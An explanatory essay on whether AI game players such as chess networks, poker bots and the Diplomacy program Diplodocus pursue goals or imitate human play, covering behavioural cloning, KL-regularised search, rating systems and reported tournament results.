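# What game performance shows about whether a model pursues goals or imitates play

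## The question, the games and how the players are trained

Artificial intelligence systems play many games of strategy, bluff and negotiation well, including chess, poker and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances and compete for territory on a map of Europe. Observers often take a system's wins as signs that it plans ahead, has the goal of winning, or intends to deceive its opponents. Whether they are right depends on how the system chooses its moves, and quite different mechanisms can produce the same move.

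In an example position late in a game of Diplomacy, France owns 17 of the map's 34 supply centres, the provinces that count towards victory, and needs 18 to win. It is autumn, when captured centres change hands. A German army stands in Munich, a supply centre, with no unit near enough to help it. France orders its army in Burgundy to attack Munich and its army in the Ruhr to support the attack. Because two units beat one, France captures Munich and wins the game.

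Three kinds of system could give these same two orders, so a spectator could not tell from the orders alone which kind was playing. A system that copies strong players could give them because people with two armies next to a weakly held centre usually take it. A system trained by reward could give them out of habit, because reward tended to follow supported attacks on lone armies in its practice games and training made such attacks more probable. A system that works out consequences could give them because Munich would be the eighteenth centre.

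Goal pursuit, as the term is used from here on, is choosing actions for their expected effect on an outcome, so that a change in the wanted outcome changes the action. Imitation is choosing actions because the players in the training data would probably have chosen them in that situation. In symbols, let U be a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. In situation s, a pure goal pursuer picks the action a that makes

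Σₒ P(o | s, a) × U(o)

as large as possible, where o runs over the possible outcomes. A pure imitator plays each action with the frequency P(a | s) that it had among the players in the data. U has no place in the imitator's rule.

Suppose the organisers of a tournament announce that a draw now scores more than a win. A goal pursuer playing France stops short of Munich and offers a draw. An imitator attacks, since its data come from people who wanted to win. The player with reward-trained habits also attacks. U shaped its probabilities during training but isn't used when it chooses a move, so only further training under the new payoffs would change them. A habit can therefore reliably serve a goal without being goal pursuit. But if the training data include people playing under both kinds of payoff, a good imitator will change its moves too, because those people did. Training by reward may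 also produce a network that computes consequences internally, so the training method alone doesn't show which kind of player a model is.

One system can also combine goal pursuit with imitation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta whose planner considered both how strong a move was and how likely it was in human games. For such a system, the sensible question is how much a move's expected result influenced the choice to play it.

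### The games

Diplomacy has no dice. Each turn, every player writes orders for all of their units, and the orders take effect at the same time. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) summarises the rules. A unit may hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit (its own side's or a foreign one) or, if it is a fleet, convoy an army across water. All units are equally strong and only one fits in a province, so a move into an occupied or contested province needs more support than the opposing side has. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France moves from Paris to Burgundy while Germany moves there from Munich, and neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseille supports the move, France takes Burgundy. If Italy then attacks Marseille in the same turn,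 that support is cut and neither side gets in. Players therefore need one another's help and have to guess one another's orders.

When a game ends in a draw, some tournaments split the points equally among the survivors and others divide them in proportion to supply centres. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) divides them in proportion to the squares of the centre counts. If three survivors hold 16, 10 and 8 centres, the leader receives 33%, 47% or 61% of the points respectively, so the rule strongly affects the incentive to keep fighting for a leader who cares about points.

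In the full game, players negotiate privately before each round of orders. Under the quick-start rules from the publisher, Renegade Game Studios, nothing said in negotiation is binding and lying is part of the game. The "no-press" variant bans messages, so players signal through their orders, for instance by supporting a foreign unit to propose an alliance. People cooperate much better when they can talk. In the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, 23.6% of the supports given to foreign units were decisive when players could write to one another privately, compared with 7.7% when messages were banned.

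The poker in most of this research is no-limit Texas hold'em, often between two players. Each player has two private cards and shares five public ones, which the dealer reveals in stages with betting in between. A player may fold, check, call, bet or raise, up to all the chips in front of them. Good strategy includes some bluffing, because opponents can learn that a player who bets only on strong hands has one whenever they bet. A bluff can therefore simply result from a good strategy that bets weak hands some of the time.

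In social deduction games, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the rest try to identify them through discussion and votes. In Werewolf, the werewolves know one another and kill a villager each night, and each day the survivors debate and vote one player out. The village wins when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number. Among Us, a video game usually set on a spaceship, adds physical evidence. Crewmates carry out tasks while impostors kill and sabotage. When someone finds a body, the players debate and vote, and the crew can also win by finishing its tasks. Blood on the Clocktower gives every player a character, most with a special ability, and has a storyteller who may give false information to players whose characters are drunk or poisoned. The good team normally wins by killing the demon, and the evil team normally wins when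 only two players are left alive. In all three games, hostile players who admit their role will usually lose, so the rules require them to lie.

Bargaining games are simpler. In the version used in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), two players divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each has private values for the items. They take turns proposing a split until one accepts, and both get nothing if they reach the turn limit without a deal. Because the values are private, a player can feign interest in the books and later "concede" them in return for the hats. Unlike poker, the game is not zero-sum, because a good split can leave both players better off than a bad one.

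### How training makes a player

Training produces a policy. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that gives a player's probability of each action in each situation. The most direct way to learn one is behavioural cloning, in which researchers collect records of other players' games and train a network to predict the recorded moves. Paquette and colleagues did this for Diplomacy with a dataset of 156,468 human games and called the result DipNet. This training rewards the network equally for correctly predicting a blunder or a brilliant move, regardless of the game's result.

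In reinforcement learning, the network acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than expected. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponents are copies of the player itself. Paquette and colleagues trained a second DipNet this way, starting from the cloned one. Half of its reward came from supply centres gained and lost during the game and half from the final result, with 34 points for a solo victory. A player that took centres for their own sake would therefore have collected a good share of the reward. In two-player zero-sum games, some self-play algorithms converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails in games with cooperation, where self-play may settle on conventions that human allies do not share.

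Search adds a calculation to the policy. Anthony and colleagues' version for Diplomacy samples a set of candidate moves from one policy and a set of likely replies from another. It applies the rules to each combination and scores the resulting position with a value network, a second network trained to estimate how the game will end. The score of a candidate c is the average over B sampled replies b,

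Q(c) = (1/B) × Σₖ V(T(s, c, bₖ)),

where T gives the next position and V its estimated value. The search picks the candidate with the highest score. This is goal pursuit by construction, though it looks only one turn ahead and considers only moves that the candidate policy happens to suggest. Anthony and colleagues then trained the policy network to predict the moves that the search had picked. A network trained like that can play the product of a calculation without repeating the calculation, which makes it an imitator of a goal pursuer.

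A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text. This is in effect behavioural cloning of the people who wrote the text, which includes game records, strategy guides and stories about liars. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program verifies. Some also train models directly on games. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of six video games, reports that reinforcement learning on the puzzles Sokoban and Tetris also improved play in other games.

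The model still needs a harness, which consists of the prompts, memory and code through which it plays. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built one that turns the map into text, computes each unit's nearest enemies and targets, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for the model. If the model gives no valid answer, the harness asks again and eventually orders the unit to hold. Such help makes a large difference to performance. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, 60% of runs without a harness (leaving out text-only models) beat random play, compared with 86.7% of runs with one.

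Prompts can also supply strategy. Duffy and colleagues found that small models held their ground too often, so they wrote increasingly aggressive instructions, ending with lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE. MOVES = VICTORY". With no change to the model, Devstral-Small (24 billion parameters) went from 3 wins in 10 games as France to 9 in 10. The gain is large, though ten games is a small sample. The idea of attacking more came from the people who wrote the prompt, so the win and any goal inferred from it should be attributed to the whole system, including the prompt.

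### What a rating records

Most claims that a system plays well rest on a rating. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number R and predicts results from differences:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

For a rating gap of 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should therefore win about 76% of the time, counting a draw as half a win. For a gap of 400 points, the figure is 91%. Only gaps matter, so a rating of 1,500 shows a player's strength only relative to the others in the pool.

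The Bradley–Terry model uses the same idea and gives each player a positive strength γ. Player A beats player B with probability γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B), and 400 × log₁₀ γ converts strength into Elo points. A gap of 200 points is a strength ratio of about 3.2 to 1. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

Plomecka and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, fit such a model to 147,015 matches among 39 language models. The ten games are chess, checkers, four in a row, dots and boxes, lines of action, poker, bargaining, a word-association game, a coin-collecting game and Dark Hex, in which players cannot see their opponent's stones. They reduce each match to a win, a draw or a loss, even a poker match of a hundred hands. They weight each result by one divided by the number of results in its game, so every game has the same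 total influence. To save money, a scheduler runs few further matches between models whose relative ranking is already clear.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points. Claude Fable 5.2 has 356, which gives Gemini an expected score of about 60% against it. But in dots and boxes, Gemini is last of the 39 and Claude is first, and the separate ratings for that game imply that Claude should win more than 99 times in 100. The overall rating averages over these differences between games. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that it treats each player as having a single strength across all games, and that it depends on which models and games are in the pool.

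A model's rating also depends on the harness. Eight models entered again with an updated harness, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Some of that rise may reflect changes in the pool, since the ratings of models whose set-up stayed the same also changed, by −27 to +19 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest rise, which is well outside that range and would increase its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

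Players with similar ratings can also play very differently. Paquette and colleagues rated their two DipNets with TrueSkill, a relative of Elo for games with many players, and got 28.1 for the cloned network and 27.4 for the self-play one, with no significant difference. The self-play network supported foreign units more often, but its support was decisive only 5.3% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the cloned network. Their results against each other also differed. A single self-play network won 14.0% of its games against six cloned ones, while a single cloned network won 6.2% against six self-play ones.

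The ratings are calculated from who played and who won, without using the moves. If a player were replaced by another that won equally often against the same opponents, the expected rating would stay the same, whether the new player calculates, copies or follows habit.

Even a leaderboard's planning score does not show whether a model plans or imitates. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 game researchers and enthusiasts to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game demands of six skills, including "search and planning" and "social and mental-state reasoning", which covers bluffing and deception. Chess received 4.93 for planning, and bargaining received 4.14 for social reasoning. A model's planning score combines its results in each game, weighted by that game's planning rating. A model that won at chess by imitating master games from its training would get the same planning score as one that won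 by calculating ahead.

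## How well a player can do by imitation alone

Chess experiments show that a system trained only to imitate can outperform the players it learned from, under conditions that researchers can state fairly exactly. They also show clones playing far worse than the players they copy. The first result weakens one argument for crediting a system with goals, which is that a copier can at best equal its teacher, so a system that plays better than everyone it learned from must be doing more than copying. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes how a mimic could outperform its expert as a common point of confusion, and answers that outperforming the expert is not generally the aim of imitation learning.

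### What a clone learns and where it goes wrong

Behavioural cloning looks for the policy π that makes this loss as small as possible:

L(π) = Σᵢ log(1/π(aᵢ | sᵢ)).

Here i indexes the recorded moves, sᵢ is the position, and aᵢ is the move the player chose in it. Suppose 60 of 100 players in some position chose move A and 40 chose move B. The average loss is 0.67 if the policy gives A a probability of 60%, 0.69 if it gives A 50%, and 0.98 if it gives A 90%. Training therefore moves the policy's probabilities towards the frequencies with which players chose each move.

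A clone that matched the demonstrators' move frequencies in every position would play as if it asked a random demonstrator for each move. Real clones often do worse, because the records cover only positions that the demonstrators reached. One odd move can take the clone into a position for which it has little data, where it is more likely to make another mistake, so errors can compound.

A clone that goes wrong on 1% of its moves in familiar positions makes an average of 0.4 bad moves in a 40-move game if it recovers after every mistake. If its first mistake instead leads to unfamiliar positions where all its later moves are bad too, the average is 7.2. In an 80-move game, the averages are 0.8 and 25. Without recovery, the average number of bad moves grows roughly with the square of the game's length as long as mistakes are rare, rather than in proportion to the length.

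*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives this squared growth as the worst case and says cloning works well when the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and has plenty of data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a bound for experts who always play the same move in the same position. With high probability, the squared distance between the clone's whole games and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of recorded games, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the chance that the bound fails. The length of the game does not appear in the bound, so cloning does not always lead to compounding errors. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) credits Ross and colleagues (2011) with a remedy for these errors, in which the clone plays and an expert supplies the right moves for the positions it reaches.

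In chess, the choice of training positions can matter more than the quality of the moves. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) further trained a strong network on puzzles with known solutions. Its accuracy on other puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. A likely reason is that a puzzle always contains a winning combination, while most positions in a game do not.

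A model can also get better at predicting a strong player's moves without becoming as strong. *CHSM8* (2026) fine-tuned a chess model separately on the moves of 14 famous players. Thirteen of the 14 copies became better at predicting their own player's moves in new games, but the copies' ratings stayed within 40 points of the base model's, which was about 1,890. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2,500. That rating is on a different scale, but the difference between the scales is too small to explain the gap.

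### Better than the players it copied

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network trained only to imitate chess players can play better than they do. The researchers trained three networks on games from the chess website Lichess, excluding players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing a board, the rules or anyone's rating. The researchers then played each network 300 times against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths. They counted a game as lost if the network failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

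None of the networks exceeded its cap when it drew its moves at the learned frequencies. When the networks nearly always played their most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 networks both reached about 1500, but the 1500 network still did not exceed its cap. The people and the networks earned their ratings against different opponents, so the 1300 network's 200-point gain is less certain than the 1000 network's 500-point gain.

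The setting that made the difference is the sampling temperature, τ. In the form that Miłosz and colleagues use, it changes the probability of each move a to

P_τ(a) = P(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b P(b)^(1/τ),

where b runs over all the legal moves. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and lower values sharpen the policy by shifting probability towards the moves that already have most of it. Suppose that demonstrators choose the better of two moves 60% of the time. A faithful clone does the same. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares the two probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, and rescales them to 69% and 31%. As τ approaches zero, the clone plays the better move every time.

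The clone still has no information about which move wins. It plays the popular move, which in this example is also the good one. If the demonstrators share a misconception and only 40% of them find the better move, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the clone's share of good moves to 31%, and lowering it to zero reduces that share to 0%.

A group can outperform its best member in the same way. Suppose three players face the same three positions, and each gets a different one wrong. Every player scores two out of three, but the majority is right all three times. A clone that always plays the most probable move is in effect taking this vote. Human players often disagree, which leaves plenty of room for this kind of improvement in chess. Maia-3, a network built to predict human moves (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*), is more accurate than all earlier systems but still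 predicts only 57.1% of moves correctly.

Zhang and colleagues prove that sharpening is necessary in their setting. They assume that k experts contribute equally to the data in every position and that the clone fits the data perfectly. The clone's policy is then the average of the experts' policies. Its average reward R is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the largest:

R(clone) = (1/k) × Σᵢ R(expertᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(expertᵢ).

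They also prove that sharpening lifts the clone above the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, always playing the most probable move would do so. The result therefore depends on the quality of the crowd's most common moves. The proof assumes that the test positions resemble the training positions, and that reward is measured one position at a time. A rating depends on whole games, so the experiment tests something the theorem doesn't cover.

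In games by the 1000 network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the network's winning chances by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the explanation that weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in their own way, so the vote removes the blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 network's training data were too uniform. They measured how widely players' choices varied in common positions and found the least variation in the games capped at 1500 and the most in those capped at 1000. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three networks, and the researchers proposed it after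 seeing the result.

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports ways for a model to outperform the experts it imitates without sharpening. It also describes an experiment in which sharpening made a large difference. A small language model was trained on statements about a fictional world by 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. At a temperature of zero, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The true answer did not need a majority, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20%.

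Abreu and colleagues then dropped the assumption that all experts contribute equally everywhere. One chess player might be right 90% of the time in openings and 50% in endgames, and another the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player is right 70% of the time overall. If each also supplies 80% of the data in their stronger phase, an unsharpened clone is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, which is better than either player. This gain requires only that people appear in the data more often where they are competent.

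*Mixture of Masters* (2026) found something similar in real chess data. It trained ten networks, each on a different grandmaster's games, and added a mechanism for choosing among them. The combination played better than an equally large one whose networks learned from randomly shuffled games, so the differences between the players were useful. However, the opponent was Stockfish at its lowest setting, so the result shows imitating networks gaining from one another's strengths at a level far below that of the grandmasters.

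The last route in Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy is hard to call imitation, because it produces answers that no demonstrator would have given. If one expert knows who founded a city and another knows where that founder was born, a model that has learned both facts may combine them to answer a question that neither expert could. Similarly, a chess network that combined two players' ideas in a position that neither understood would no longer be choosing a move because the players in its data would probably have chosen it. But combining their ideas would not in itself mean that the network was choosing the move for its effect on the result.

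### Copying a planner

A model can also learn by imitating a chess engine instead of human players. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in about 530 million positions from human games. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and it had 50 milliseconds for each move. A network with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network predicts a value for each legal move and plays the move with the highest value, without searching.

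The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think the evidence is too weak for that label, since ratings from fast online games run high and nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls. Against other programs, the network rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish it learned from rated 2713. Under the Elo formula, that gap means Stockfish should score about 92% against the network. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that their method could produce a network much better than the program it learns from.

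Simple memorisation does not explain these results. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But its skill depended on familiar kinds of position. Ruoss and colleagues found that a smaller version of the network's rating fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order.

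Whether this counts as imitation depends on which of Stockfish's outputs the network copies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that predicts only Stockfish's preferred move. That is behavioural cloning of a planner, and the clone would go on playing winning moves if its owners wanted it to lose. The main version copies Stockfish's evaluations and then picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Its owners could make it play to lose by having it pick the lowest, with no further training. Its knowledge comes from imitation, but it selects moves by goal pursuit, using a goal that the programmers wrote into the selection rule. (Whether such networks also work out future moves internally, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) investigates for one of them, is a separate matter.)

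A chess rating does not show whether a network copies moves or chooses them by predicted value. With equal amounts of data, the version that cloned preferred moves was 252 points weaker than the one that chose by predicted value. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the cloned version was weaker because it had less to learn from, since a single best move does not show how good the others were. Results from Monroe and colleagues support this suspicion. They trained a network on games by the engine Leela Chess Zero, including the full spread of moves that its search had considered. The network rated 2374 when it played the move it predicted the search was most likely to favour, and 2466 when it chose by predicted result. On the same scale, Ruoss and colleagues' network, which also chooses by predicted result, rated 2299. The teachers and network designs differ, so these ratings are not a fair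 comparison of the methods, but they show that a system can reach a rating in the 2300s either by copying moves or by choosing them for their consequences.

Ruoss and colleagues' networks sometimes play winning positions aimlessly because their predictions are too coarse to tell a quick win from a slow one. The training data gave every forced win the same value, 100%. In one game, a network could have forced checkmate in three moves but instead played a check that led to mate in five. Since it has no memory of its previous moves, it can switch between winning plans and occasionally fail to win. The researchers therefore added a rule that lets Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all have predicted values above 99%. The network was maximising its predicted chance of winning at every move, even when its switching between plans might have suggested that it was not trying to win.

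### The lookup table

In the extreme case of copying, the player works out nothing for itself. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that converses by typing out stored replies. Block reasons that only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a large team could in principle list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible. Given what a person has typed so far, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin that way, picks one and types its next line. Although it can reply sensibly to anything, Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that the capacity to behave sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how the behaviour is produced.

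Block's argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to goals. A table that listed a good move for every chess position would win games without considering the consequences of any move. If it also had separate entries for every scoring rule a tournament might use, its moves would change with the scoring rule, as the moves of a player pursuing a goal would.

He also has a chess example that needs no giant table. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and passes each one's moves on to the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones either wins one game and loses one or draws both. He always scores 50%, and a rating based on those games would put him at the grandmasters' level.

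The usual objection to the talking machine is its size. Block discusses an estimate that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. That reply works against anyone who thinks that strong play involves goals by definition, but it is less useful for explaining how an actual system wins. A network of 270 million parameters cannot store an entry for every position, and nearly every new game soon reaches positions absent from the training data, so the network must have learned regularities that carry over to new positions.

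But a system can learn such regularities and still be an imitator. Zhang and colleagues trained networks only to predict human moves, and these networks also coped with new positions. The table would be impossibly large, which rules out pure storage but not this kind of imitation. Block adds that anyone who defines intelligence as sensible behaviour produced without an explosion of computation has already accepted his main point, since that definition depends on the inner process.

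### Which scores copying can explain

Imitation can account for a score if the training data contain players of that strength, or many weaker players who make different mistakes. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an early OpenAI language model, had a chess rating of 1755 against programs in Ruoss and colleagues' tests. Published records include many games by much stronger players, so copying is enough to explain that rating. Copying is also enough to explain the results of any language model that plays chess better than most people.

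Beating the best demonstrator is also too weak a test. A better comparison is with a clone trained on the same games that always plays its most probable move, since this shows how much strength imitation can gain from pooling and sharpening the players' choices. Zhang and colleagues' network suggests that a clone of players rated no higher than 1500 would itself play at about 1500. If another system learned from the same games alone and played at 2200, copying those players' moves would be a poor explanation of its strength.

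Imitation also fails to explain skill when a player had nobody to copy. Leela Chess Zero began with a random network and improved by learning from games played by its own search-assisted versions. The trained network imitates a search, and that may be all it does when it plays without searching. But its skill could only have come from the search and the results of the games.

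## What training to win changes

Training with reward can lead a player to moves that nobody in its training data would have made. In Diplomacy, it can also lead the player away from the habits people use to signal to one another and keep alliances, and a player without allies usually does badly. Researchers at Meta responded by building players that combine imitation and reward in adjustable proportions. Their experiments on Diplomacy without messages make it possible to compare how strong a player is with how much its choice of move depends on the expected result, which ratings alone don't allow.

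### A penalty for leaving human play

The method, piKL, comes from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. A network first learns to imitate human moves. Its policy, τ, then becomes the anchor policy, which is the imitation policy that the player pays a penalty for leaving. The player looks for the policy π that makes this utility as large as possible:

U(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ).

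Here Q(a) is the expected reward of move a, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from τ:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on moves that people rarely choose.

With only one player, the expected rewards don't depend on anyone else's policy, and the best policy is

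π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that the utility can be rewritten as λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the penalty in the second disappears only when π equals π*.

Suppose people choose move A 10% of the time and move B 90%, and A earns 1 more reward than B. The player chooses A about 11% of the time at λ = 10, 45% at λ = 0.5, and 99.96% at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the shift from 10% to 45% raises the expected reward by 0.35 and adds a penalty of 0.20. Always playing A would raise the expected reward by 0.90 but add a penalty of 1.15, so the player chooses A far less often than that.

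If the payoffs are reversed, so that A is worth 1 less than B, the player with λ = 10 chooses A 9% of the time instead of 11%, while the player with λ = 0.5 chooses it 1.5% of the time instead of 45%. Both follow the same formula, but the λ = 10 player is nearly a pure imitator and the λ = 0.5 player responds strongly to the outcome. Goal pursuit in such a player is a matter of degree, which λ controls. If the anchor never plays a move, τ(a) is zero, and no reward can make the player choose that move.

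Reinforcement learning of language models often uses the same kind of penalty, with the model as it was before this training serving as the anchor. The trained model is then a reweighted version of the earlier one. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours that a model learned in pretraining. A language model that bluffs more often after being rewarded for winning may have learned how to bluff from human writing, with the reward changing only how often it does so.

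In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what six other players do. The program therefore takes up to 30 likely moves for each player from the cloned network and simulates the turn many times. A value network trained on human games scores the resulting positions. After each simulation, every player shifts towards the moves that would have scored well against the others' recent choices, subject to the penalty. The program then plays the average of its policies over all the simulations.

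At λ = 0.1, this player predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone did, in 226 games kept out of the training data. Against six copies of the clone, it scored 1.4 times as much as a seventh copy would have. A much weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, made the player stronger but somewhat less accurate at predicting people's orders. In games among a pool of eight programs, that version averaged 32.9% of the points and the clone 7.9%, where an equal share among seven players is 14.3%. It also slightly outscored a search with no penalty, which averaged 31.3%.

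So two players can match human orders equally often while one is clearly stronger, which makes the share of human-looking moves a poor measure of how much a player considers results. In the same paper's chess experiments, adding search to Maia, an earlier version of the human-move predictor in the previous section, raised its accuracy on players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. In both chess and Go, some search settings predicted human moves better than the plain network did and also won more than 90% of games against it. In chess, search improved prediction more for stronger players, probably because they consider consequences themselves and a model that never does so misses some of their moves. Human-like play is therefore weak evidence of mere imitation when the humans were pursuing goals.

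### Diplodocus among people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the penalty into self-play and called the resulting player Diplodocus. They compared it with two other players that had the same network design. DORA started from random networks and learned entirely by self-play. BRBot learned to maximize its score against six clones of human players, with no penalty on its own moves.

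Diplodocus assumes that some of the other players stay close to human habit (high λ) and others care mostly about the score (low λ), but it does not know which type it faces. In training, Diplodocus-Low drew λ from 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High drew it from 0.01 and 0.1. In real games, both versions chose their own orders using λ = 0.0001 on every turn after the first. Scores run from 0 to 1, and at that λ an advantage of 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point, multiplies a move's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in the one-player formula. Human play therefore put almost no direct restraint on how Diplodocus pursued its score. It mainly shaped what Diplodocus expected of the other players and, through that, how much Diplodocus estimated a position was worth.

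Each of the four programs played 50 games against people, with one program and six people in each game. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that one player was a program but not which. The programs also played 1,000 games each in a pool of other programs, most of which relied on networks trained on human games. The table gives average scores with one standard error.

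| Player | How it learned | Against people | Against programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human anchor | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human anchor | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | Practice against human clones | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The gap of 14 points between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error of 5 points. The gap of 4 points between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly 6, so the games with humans don't establish which is better. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the results do not prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players. One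 human averaged 25% over 13 games and another 22% over 57. The main evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot comes from the games against programs, where the gap is about ten points. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

DORA does poorly among people in seven-player Diplomacy, although an earlier version of its method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player form of the game. Among copies of itself, it does very well. DORA and Diplodocus both trained for reward, so "trained to win" describes them equally well, but DORA learned to win by playing copies of itself. Starting from human play is not enough to prevent this. A variant that began as a clone of human play and then trained without the penalty drifted away from human moves and scored only 15% in the pool of programs.

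Three Diplomacy experts also judged the programs' play without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest player, but they disagreed sharply about Diplodocus-Low. One admired "a clear directionality to what it does" and called its strength exceptional. Another thought it very weak, because it abandoned its own position for questionable adventures that generally failed. The third thought it very strong. Each expert read 28 games that the other two did not see, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, these skilled observers came away with different impressions of whether the same program played with a purpose.

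Some of the experts' remarks fit what is known about how the programs work. The expert who admired Diplodocus-Low noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes throwing away the trust it had just built. The program does run a new calculation each turn, looking only one turn ahead. The experts complained that DORA misjudged what people would do. One saw it repeatedly play as if Russia would not attack, apparently without accounting for vindictiveness. DORA had trained only against copies of itself, so it had little opportunity to learn about grudges.

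### Moves outside the human repertoire

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. In it, the expert player Markus Zijlstra describes several games with Diplodocus. People usually play Germany as an army power, but Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. This should have been dangerous, but most French players did not attack, because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them. In another game, as England, Diplodocus gave up its entire homeland, where a country must build its new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

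In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres early on, which people often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they needed no support, which he read as an offer to work together. When he accepted and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

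A person who played this way would probably have planned the betrayal, but Diplodocus may simply have chosen the orders with the best predicted score on each turn. Those orders would have signalled friendship while Austria was guarded and attacked once it was not. A value network can learn that a trusting neighbour is an advantage without the program ever planning a later betrayal. The moves fit a long plan and a series of short calculations equally well.

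The German opening is more informative about the effect of reward. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players, himself included, could improve their average results with it. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning favouring the highest average reward, whereas people often give extra weight to the worst case. A model that only imitated experienced players would have been as cautious as they are. Diplodocus had such players as its anchor and took the risk anyway, which suggests that it chose the opening for its predicted score and not because of the players' habits.

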